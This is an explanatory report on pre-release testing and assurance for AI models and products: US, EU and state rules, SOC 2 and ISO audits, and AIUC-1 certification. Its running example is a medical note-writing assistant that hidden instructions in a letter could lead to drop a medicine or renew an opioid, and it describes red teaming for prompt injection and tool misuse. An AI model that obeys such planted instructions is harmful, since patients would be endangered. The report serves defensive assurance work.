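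The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. If the test questions about hacking were published, developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. The case for keeping the rules on who tests what, and for how long, secret is weaker. Without those rules, a hospital that hears that a model has "passed government testing" can't tell what the model did to pass.

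The government's specialist testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also had a difficult year. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

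The UK AI Security Institute has published much more about its methods and results, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and that access now also depends partly on the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies didn't respond to Kelly's request for confirmation.

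If the request becomes routine, the institute may often test models only after their public release. Its findings would still help developers repair their safeguards, but they could no longer inform the decision to launch. Even when the institute gets early access, it can't insist on seeing the final version, as its experience with GPT-5.5 showed.

### What the law requires before release

Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. They require tests, documents or both, and differ most in what the authorities can do after a release.

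The EU AI Act has the strictest rules. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. Since August 2025, developers of new models of this kind have had to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

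The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand. The accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets out part of the procedure. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set limits on acceptable risk in advance and to release a model only if its risks fall within them. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by its release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Code makes the procedure in METR's template close to compulsory, but some companies can still be stricter than others because each developer chooses its own limits.

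California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a published framework is now illegal, which partly answers the complaint that developers' promises aren't binding, but a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

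The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. According to Amodei, Anthropic also helped to pass a transparency law in Illinois in 2026.

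These laws apply to the developer that trained the language model. They don't require the small vendor to red-team the note-writing assistant, although other rules may apply to the assistant as a medical or business product.

### Whether companies, evaluators or governments should decide

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that its staff know the model best and can act on a suspicion. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and withheld Mythos Preview from public release even though its own rules allowed a launch. A regulator that had to justify each order in court might have been slower in both cases.

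Competition is the main objection. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" but argues that a careful company can also start a "race to the top". He asks people who choose a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster, and that even the safety standards at the "top" are far too low.

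Investors may punish caution less than people assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on news of the November delay. But a single day's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay to training is much cheaper than withdrawing a product that customers already use.

Independent evaluators help even when a developer has good intentions, because the developer still decides what to disclose. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes, in a passage that Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with employee-like access can notice omissions and talk to the testers who felt that something was off.

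A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can pick a lenient one. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules would therefore ban financial ties between companies and their evaluators and create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder. Expertise is also scarce. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Six people, however capable, can't examine everything that a company of Anthropic's size builds.

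Developers also have a fair reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report could help a rival or an attacker. METR's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for the public version. It would be less reasonable if a regulator received only the edited text, because someone with the power to stop a launch needs to see the evidence.

Only a government can impose the same delay on every competitor in its territory, though foreign rivals could continue. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass official tests before entering service. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he favours blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Under current US arrangements, developers can mostly decide for themselves whether to launch. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on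 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, and the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). For now it is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

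The events of 2026 make it easy to argue against government control. Officials stopped Fable 5 without a written explanation, the testing framework is secret, and the expert centre has lost much of its independence. An official with unrestricted power to stop launches could also use it against a company the government dislikes, or spare one it favours. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* traces the company's quarrel with the administration back to well before Fable. In February, the president banned federal use of Claude, and in March, a judge blocked the ban and called it retaliation for the company's speech.

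Legislation could reduce these dangers. In its statement on the Fable order, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In practice, this would mean published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. But legislation takes time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. Amodei expects very powerful AI within a year or two.

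The record supports dividing the work among independent evaluators, government and developers. Evaluators whom the developer didn't choose should establish what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A government agency should be able to stop a release when the results fall below a legal minimum standard, and should have to give its reasons when it does. Developers should stay free to hold back a model that meets the standard, because nobody else is likely to act on the sort of unease GPT-4o's testers felt.

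## The case for SOC 2 and ISO audits of AI products

Government testers and embedded evaluators will probably never visit a thirty-person company that sells a note-writing assistant to hospitals. But the company can hire an accounting firm for a SOC 2 audit and a certification body for an ISO audit, and most hospitals already know how to read the resulting reports and certificates. For a small vendor, an audit may be the only evidence from outside the company.

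Supporters of these audits also point out that an AI product is mostly an ordinary cloud service. The assistant keeps recordings of medical consultations on rented servers, and a stolen password or a former contractor's account could expose thousands of them without anyone attacking the model. The outdated video component that Microsoft's red team found was also an ordinary software weakness. Security auditors have looked for these problems for years. The AICPA's guidance for SOC 2 mentions regular vulnerability scans, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that a revision that year added the testing and installation of software patches.

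Audits are also easier to repeat than red teaming. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) says that criteria for this kind of work must be objective, complete and precise enough to "permit reasonably consistent measurements". Many red-team results would fail that test, since a different grader or more attempts can change which model looks safer. Accountants may disagree about whether a control is good enough, but they judge it against the same published criteria, which next year's report will use again.

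Buyers also know the format. SOC reports date from 2011 and are now among the most popular examinations of their type, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The article warns that some firms rush the work, but a carefully done report lets a hospital's security team read the tests line by line.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

KPMG, an accounting firm that sells these examinations, says in its guide *SOC2* (2025) that the vendor's management first identifies the services and system, chooses the categories, type of report and period, and decides how to treat suppliers. Management then writes a description of the system for the auditor to examine.

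Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists the titles of the AICPA's 61 criteria. A report on security alone uses the 33 common criteria, and each of the other four categories adds more. Processing integrity matters most for the accuracy of the notes, because it covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A draft that leaves out a patient's warfarin, for example, is incomplete. Yet vendors seldom choose this category, according to Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024), because people associate it with payroll and other transactions. The hospital may therefore have to ask for it.

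The SOC 2 criteria are general, so what the auditor tests depends largely on what the vendor has promised. Many of the criteria require controls that "meet the entity's objectives", which in SOC 2 are the vendor's commitments to customers and its requirements for the system. Commitments usually appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements. If the vendor promises in its standard contract to red-team every release and hold back any that exceeds the allergy limit, the auditor has a specific commitment to test. A promise to a single hospital is less likely to appear in the report, because management decides which commitments are principal.

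A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, so the vendor might have written its release procedure a week earlier and never used it. In a type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, often a year. KPMG suggests that newcomers consider starting with type 1. Reports usually appear 30 to 45 days after the period ends, so even a new one doesn't cover the most recent month.

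Management then signs an assertion. The chief financial officer of Mango Practice, which makes software for accountants, signed one in Mango (2026), a type 2 report for the year to 30 November 2025. He asserted that the company's controls had worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it kept its commitments. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but it isn't a guarantee.

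The auditor tests the controls by interviewing staff, inspecting records, watching people work and sometimes repeating a procedure. Interviews alone are the weakest method because the auditor is taking the vendor's word. For a control that operates many times a year, the auditor normally checks a sample.

If one of the sampled releases has no approval, the auditor reports an exception. A single exception doesn't necessarily change the opinion, since other controls may have covered the gap. If the problem is serious enough that the vendor failed to meet a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion. An adverse opinion means serious problems are widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion. *SOC 2 report contents explained* points out that a company with a qualified opinion can still say it "has" a SOC 2. The hospital should therefore read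 the opinion first and the exceptions next.

It should also look for what the auditor assumed. Mango's assertion holds only if its suppliers and customers ran certain controls. ANS (2025), a report on a British technology company, doesn't cover Microsoft Azure, which hosts the company's services. It lists the types of control that ANS assumes Microsoft has, but doesn't disclose Microsoft's actual controls. In the report on QuesTek Innovations (2025), the auditor states that it didn't examine the controls that customers must run.

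The note-writing vendor's report might depend on the model developer deleting transcripts on schedule and the hospital closing the accounts of doctors who leave. The hospital can ask the vendor to show that it has read the developer's own SOC 2 report. The hospital has to assign someone to carry out its own controls, because the vendor's auditor won't notice if nobody does.

### How ISO certification works

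The ISO certificates cover a management system, the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle a kind of risk. The certification process is nearly the same for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

The vendor first defines the scope. It then assesses its risks, decides how to treat each one, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists and justifies the controls it has selected. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the vendor to compare its selection with the standard's own list and explain any controls it leaves out.

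Auditors visit in two stages. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes how the audit firm Schellman does this for the AI standard. In stage 1, which takes a day or two, auditors read the documents and check the system's design. Stage 2 usually follows four to 12 weeks later and lasts from three days to nine or more. Auditors then examine how the system works in practice, including all the selected controls. The vendor has to deal with any nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, before it gets the certificate.

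The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the original audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. A full audit is due when the certificate expires. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued Google's advertising business an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that runs from May 2024 to May 2027. A different Google certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024) applies only to the listed services and locations, and only in connection with a statement of applicability dated 11 August 2023. A hospital that asks for the statement should check that it has the version named on the certificate.

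Supporters sometimes overstate what these documents show. In a later version of the advertising certificate, EY CertifyPoint (2025) warns that, because auditors rely on samples, the certificate doesn't express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. It also omits the detailed tests that a type 2 SOC 2 report contains. The certificate's advantage is that auditors examine how the vendor finds and ranks its risks, so an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report complement each other.

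### What the AI standard adds

ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. The most distinctive is the impact assessment of how the vendor's AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that this comes before the risk assessment and shapes it. For example, an ordinary security assessment might treat a cardiologist's letter as confidential data to protect, while in an impact assessment the vendor should also consider what happens to the patient if an AI assistant reads the letter and leaves out the warfarin.

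The standard also covers the product's whole life cycle. Its control on verification and validation requires the vendor to document how it will test the system and by what criteria, and the accompanying guidance mentions criteria for release. Another control requires the vendor to write a deployment plan and check that the product meets the relevant requirements before it goes live. After launch, the vendor has to monitor performance, make repairs and manage updates. These requirements are close to a release gate, although the vendor decides how strict the gate is.

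The organisation has to state whether it produces, provides or uses the AI. The note-writing company provides a product built on somebody else's model, so it may share some duties with that model's developer. Manimbo and Sigman add that the certified scope names the AI systems it covers, so the hospital can easily check whether the assistant is included.

Google's ISO/IEC 42001 page notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", while Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025) describes compliance with the 38 controls as a requirement for certification. Both descriptions can hold because an organisation has to consider the whole list and justify its selection, but has a lot of freedom in how it carries out each control. For example, two vendors could both satisfy the verification control, one with 300 poisoned letters and the other with a short spelling test.

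A good auditor would question the spelling test, but that takes knowledge of AI. Someone who has spent ten years checking password policies may not know that the text of a letter can contain instructions to a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It requires certifiers to use audit teams that understand AI systems and their risks, and to allow enough time for the systems in scope.

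Accreditation gives the hospital some reassurance that a certifier follows such rules. Schellman says that an accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and its staff's competence, watches it carry out an audit, and repeats the process every year. Schellman sells accredited audits, so it has an interest in promoting them, but its advice to choose an accredited certifier is sound.

### Where a red-team report enters the audit file

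None of the three audits explicitly requires adversarial testing of an AI model. Each allows it as evidence, and some come closer to requiring it than others.

| Audit | Where the auditor might use a red-team report | What testing is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Evaluating controls, tracking weaknesses until someone fixes them, and testing and approving changes | Some evaluation of controls and some testing of changes; penetration testing is only an example |
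| ISO/IEC 27001 | Assessing risks, testing security during development, and managing changes | Security testing, if the vendor has selected that control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assessing impacts and risks, verifying the system, approving deployment, and monitoring | Documented verification, if the vendor has selected that control, by methods it chooses |

In SOC 2, penetration testing appears under the criterion on evaluating controls, but only as a "point of focus", an illustration of how a company might meet the criterion. The AICPA states that an examination doesn't have to assess whether each point of focus is addressed. A vendor could therefore get a favourable opinion without a penetration test or any test of whether its model can be made to drop an allergy.

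ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to requiring red teaming. Schellman lists red teaming among the themes of new AI laws that the standard also addresses. A vendor could still choose accuracy tests on normal consultations instead if its risk assessment supported that choice. But if the product reads letters from outside the hospital, an assessment that supported this choice would have to overlook prompt injection, and a competent auditor should object.

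Defenders of audits can reply that the lack of a named test is partly an advantage. Red-team methods change every few months, while international standards take years to revise, so a standard that listed specific attacks would soon be out of date. This is a good reason not to prescribe specific attacks, but a weaker reason not to require any attack testing.

An audit is more useful once a vendor adopts red teaming as one of its controls, because the auditor can then check that the tests took place, that someone reported the findings to management, and that someone tracked each finding until the vendor fixed or accepted it. The AICPA's criterion on deficiencies covers this kind of follow-up.

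Anthropic (2025) announced that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate independently validated a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring". However, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists certification and pre-deployment testing separately. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has a testing process, but a buyer still needs the system card to find the success rate of an attack on a particular Claude model.

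A company that already has a SOC 2 examination but can't afford a full AI management system can buy a cheaper "SOC 2+" report from Schellman. The accountant also tests the 38 controls from ISO/IEC 42001 and includes the results in the report. The AI industry has proposed other additions, but this one uses existing standards.

### One release approval in three audits

The vendor might write a control that no version of the assistant goes live until a red team has tested that version and the medical director has reviewed the open findings and signed the approval. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the AICPA's 2022 guidance also calls for companies to separate these jobs so that nobody can test or approve their own work. In a company of thirty people, an engineer from another team may have to run the tests.

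Each release produces a record with the version number, the red-team report, the decision on each finding, and the date and time of the signature. For the version with the warfarin fix, the record also includes the director's written acceptance of the residual risk.

The SOC 2 auditor begins with a complete list of releases. The list should come from the system that installs new versions, not from the file of approvals, because a release that skipped approval would not appear there. The auditor then picks a sample and checks each release against its record to see whether the red team tested the same version and whether the director signed before it went live.

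Suppose one version went live on a Friday evening, but the director didn't sign off on it until Monday. If the vendor's emergency procedure allows this and the staff followed it, the control worked. Otherwise the auditor reports an exception, and the hospital can ask what was in that release.

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor can use the same records to check change management and security testing. The auditor may also ask whether the vendor's list of risks includes hidden instructions in letters, and who is responsible for that risk.

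The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor starts earlier, with the impact assessment. If it lists missing medicines as a serious harm, the test plan should cover them, and the approval should show that the product met the vendor's own criteria. If the red team never tests for a harm listed in the assessment, the auditor has good grounds to report a nonconformity. The auditor then looks at monitoring after launch. A vendor that depends on the on-screen warning should be checking that it still appears. Of the three audits, this one comes closest to judging whether the red team tested the right things.

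Probably the best argument for combining audits with release gates is that an audit can reveal when a vendor ignores its own limit. Without one, a vendor can ignore the limit when a customer is waiting, and nobody outside would know. With an annual audit, there is a fair chance that the auditor will compare the limit with the releases and publish any difference in a report that customers read. The auditor can notice that a vendor launched a product with seven successful attacks in 100 when its limit was one, even without knowing whether that limit is right.

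The control has a gap, though. The developer may update its model without the vendor releasing anything. The vendor's list of releases would then look complete even though the assistant had changed. The vendor should stay on a fixed version of the model it rents, if the developer allows this, and treat every switch to a new version as a release that needs approval.

### What a sample of 25 releases can miss

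An auditor who checks a random sample of releases can miss all the ones that skipped approval. The chance of this is calculated the same way as the chance that every attack in a series fails. If 10% of releases skipped approval, a sample of 25 has a 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, chance of including none of them. If 2% did, the chance is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

| Share of releases that skipped approval | Chance that a sample of 25 misses all of them | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
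|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |

A clean sample of 25 is good evidence that the vendor doesn't routinely ignore its procedure, but the true rate of skipped approvals could still be as high as 11%.

The formula assumes that the vendor has many more releases than the auditor samples. A small vendor may have only 50 in a year, in which case a sample of 25 is more likely to catch a skipped approval. If five of the 50 releases skipped approval, the chance of missing all five falls to about 2.5%. If only one did, the auditor has an even chance of missing it. A vendor with 12 releases a year can show the auditor all of them.

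Skipped approvals probably aren't spread evenly either. People are more likely to skip a step late on a Friday or just before a big customer goes live, and those releases may also be the riskiest. So the hospital can ask the vendor for the approval record of every release that changed the model, its instructions or the way it reads documents. There may be only five or six of these a year.

The vendor can also make sampling less important by automating the gate. If its software blocks the installation of any version without a signed approval, the auditor can test that block directly, then check who can override it and how often they have. This is stronger evidence than 25 signatures. The automated gate also protects the medical director, because a colleague under pressure can't launch first and ask her to sign later.

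### What the largest developers' certificates cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have SOC 2 reports and both ISO certificates for some of their products. These reports and certificates are useful to the note-writing vendor, which sends every transcript to one of these companies or a competitor, but their scopes vary.

| Company | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
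| OpenAI | API and business versions of ChatGPT | API and most business versions of ChatGPT | Consumer and business products, and models |
| Anthropic | Commercial products, including the API | Commercial products, including the API | Its AI management system, listed for commercial products |
| Google | Many cloud services, including Gemini for Google Cloud | Many cloud services, including Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
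| Microsoft | Azure and other cloud services | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other cloud services | Microsoft 365 Copilot and seven other AI products |

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. It doesn't cover processing integrity, the category about complete and accurate processing. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the API and ChatGPT for Healthcare as in scope for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard, and ChatGPT Business as in scope for only two of the three.

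OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 scope is wider than that of its SOC 2 report, which covers the API and business services. Its *Security & privacy* page describes an AI management system that covers consumer and business products as well as the models. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal ChatGPT account is using a product within that system but outside the SOC 2 report's scope, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the report if its staff use their own accounts.

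Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and both types of SOC 2 report for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer plans to a separate page. Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a document for the state of Texas, describes Claude for Enterprise as running in an environment assessed under SOC 2 type 2. A hospital could easily mistake this description of where the assistant runs for a claim about its answers.

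Google publishes its audit scope by service. Google Cloud lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for Gemini for Google Cloud, a group of assistants for its cloud customers. But coverage differs between products with similar names, so a vendor should look up the exact service it uses. In the table from Google Cloud (2026), Gemini Enterprise has a mark in all four columns, while Generative AI on Vertex AI, a service for building products on Google's models, has a mark in two.

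Microsoft's list is the most relevant to a hospital. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish report, counts eight Microsoft products with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. One of them, Dragon Copilot, drafts clinical notes and would compete directly with the small vendor's assistant. For ISO/IEC 27001, Microsoft lists Azure, which is audited once a year, and many other services.

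The latest audit of Microsoft 365 Copilot also shows why it helps to know the stages of certification. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* describes a "recertification" with no nonconformities, a year after the first certificate in March 2025. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls it a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year certification cycle. A clean result is good, but surveillance audits are shorter than full certification audits and usually check only some of the controls.

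CentrumXP reports that between the two audits, Microsoft 365 Copilot went from relying mainly on one family of models to using several. The certificate remained valid throughout because it covers how Microsoft manages AI, not a particular model. Supporters can reasonably call this a strength, since a hospital wants a supplier that can change models without losing control of the process. But the hospital has to ask for separate tests to learn how the newer models handle a poisoned letter.

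A large developer's certificate doesn't cover companies that build on its models. Collab365 notes that Microsoft's doesn't even cover how a customer has set up Copilot, including who can open which files. A small vendor therefore needs its own certificate, which it can get without training a model. ServiceNow, a business software company, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI products that use both its own models and other companies'. When the note-writing vendor sends the hospital certificates, the hospital should first check whose name is on them and then whether the assistant is in scope.

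## The case for assurance built for AI systems

People who want assurance designed for AI think general audits test the wrong thing. A hospital can confirm that a certificate names the right company and covers its assistant, yet still know nothing about the notes the assistant writes. For example, a note that leaves out a patient's warfarin is just as dangerous however well the vendor encrypts it.

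### What a clean SOC 2 report can leave out

Suppose two vendors each give the hospital a type 2 SOC 2 report on security, with the same favourable opinion from the auditor. The first vendor has promised its customers that it encrypts recordings, closes the accounts of departing staff within a day and tests its backups. Its auditor tests the controls behind those promises and finds no exceptions. The second vendor makes the same promises and also promises to red-team every release, so its auditor inspects the red-team records too. The first report contains no tested control on the accuracy of the notes, the data used to train the model or hidden instructions in letters. A hospital that compares only the opinions will think it has equal evidence about the two products.

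Neither auditor has made a mistake, because each tested what the vendor had promised. The AICPA's current criteria date from 2017, before products like this existed. The AICPA issued new guidance in 2022, but Hicks and Dettloff's *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates* explains that the requirements stayed the same and companies could keep their existing controls.

An auditor can fit AI into the existing criteria if the vendor wants this. The accounting firm Baker Tilly recommends adding AI-specific risks to a company's SOC 2 controls, and KPMG teaches companies how data quality, bias and model reliability may affect an examination. But a vendor whose assistant often omits medicines has the most reason to leave these subjects out of the audit. This is probably the best argument for a standard with compulsory AI tests, since vendors will tend to choose voluntary tests when they expect to pass.

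Defenders of SOC 2 can reply that the hospital is free to demand a promise about red teaming from the vendor and have the auditor test whether the vendor keeps it. A large hospital group might manage this, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

ISO/IEC 42001 narrows the gap because its auditors consider how the AI could affect patients, but the vendor still chooses the tests. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. *Response to Consultation* argues that a supplier's certificates don't show that a particular use of its AI is properly set up and controlled. AIUC acknowledges that this limit also applies to the certificate it sells.

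### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also promotes its own alternative. Its AI Controls Matrix lists controls for AI, with separate guidance for different kinds of company, such as model suppliers. In the Alliance's STAR for AI programme, companies assess themselves against the matrix or bring in an outside assessor.

Much of the checking is document review. To examine a developer's policies on model assurance, an auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* checks that the policies exist, that an executive has signed them and that the relevant staff have had training. The auditor also checks that the policies cover automated model updates, retraining and software libraries from other companies. Checking for updates is useful to the note-writing vendor, whose assistant can change when the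 developer updates the model. But the auditor could complete all these steps without prompting the model.

The Alliance's guidance for developers recommends assessment methods "including adversarial testing where applicable", carried out by people independent of the teams that build and run the system. But a company could interpret "where applicable" narrowly, and the independent assessor could be a colleague from another department.

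The matrix is therefore better for comparing vendors than for showing how their products behave. If both vendors in the example answered the same questions about prompt injection, the hospital would at least see that only one of them tests for it. A self-assessment is enough for this first comparison, as long as the hospital remembers that each vendor wrote its own answers.

### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

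AIUC publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, which can choose and carry out actions with some independence. An assistant that orders blood tests would clearly count as an agent, while one that only drafts notes would be a borderline case. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company certified under the standard, counts 51 requirements in six areas. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists the areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The controls that apply depend on what the agent can do.

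AIUC-1 differs most from SOC 2 and the ISO standards in requiring testers to attack the product. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must have third parties test its agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, including deception and high-risk advice. The testers also look for answers outside the agent's intended purpose and other serious failures on the company's list of risks.

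Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, describes certification as a three-step process. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to extract data or make the agent misuse its tools. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls, after which AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. The outside auditors therefore mainly examine how the company is run, while AIUC tests the system with attacks.

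AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. An auditor would look at the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on its transactions and the record of its actions. A tester would then try to get the agent to take forbidden actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The final record would include the pass mark, the findings, the fixes, the retest results and the residual risk.

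The same method would suit a version of the assistant that can renew prescriptions. An auditor could check that the software allows it to renew only approved medicines, and a tester could plant an instruction to renew an opioid in a cardiologist's letter and see whether the assistant renews it. In AIUC's example, human approval of sensitive actions is an optional control, so a hospital that wants a doctor to approve every renewal should write this into the contract.

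AIUC also prefers records of an agent's actions to the model's explanation of them. A model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, so an auditor who relies on it could get a false account of a mistake. A log that shows which letter the assistant read, which tool it used and who approved the action is much easier to check.

In AIUC's refund example, the institution, not the assessor, decides whether to use the agent. An AIUC-1 certificate can therefore provide evidence for a release gate, but the vendor and the hospital must still decide what they will accept.

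KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection, before certification. If 900 tests were spread evenly over nine kinds of failure, each kind would get 100. Even if those 100 tests were independent and found no failures, the true failure rate for that kind could still be about 3%. Such testing is much better evidence than an audit with no attacks, but it wouldn't establish that the note-writing assistant meets its limit of one successful attack in 100.

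The product can also change between quarterly tests. If the developer updates its model at a random point in that period, the next test will be about six and a half weeks away on average, and up to 13. AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after important changes to its model, instructions, tools, data sources or permissions. The vendor's regression test can cover the weeks between the quarterly tests.

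AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* mentions a January 2026 revision that added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision keeps the standard current, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. Buyers therefore need to know which version each agent was certified against.

### What insurance adds

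AIUC links its standard to insurance for losses that agents cause. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Danny, a guest from Schellman, discuss the connection with Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. The episode's summary argues that a tester backed by insurance has "skin in the game". Somebody may have to pay for the damage if the tester passes a dangerous agent, while an ordinary auditor who misses the same danger may lose only a client.

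Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million and argues that insurance will discipline companies faster than any governance framework. An insurer that can price the risk of jailbreaks and data leaks can charge more for a careless product or refuse to insure it.

This incentive depends on the size of the insured losses. Suppose an insurer thinks the assistant has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk justifies a discount of only about $5,000, which wouldn't pay for much red teaming. If the claim were $20 million, the discount would be about $100,000, which might be enough. Refusing to insure the assistant could have more effect than either discount if the hospital won't buy an uninsured product.

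The incentive also depends on who pays the claims. If insurers at Lloyd's pay and AIUC loses only future business, AIUC's stake is smaller than "skin in the game" suggests. Neely advises directors to ask what the insurer has excluded. This is good advice for the hospital too, because a policy that excludes injuries to patients would give the insurer no financial reason to care about missing warfarin.

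### Changes to SOC 2 itself

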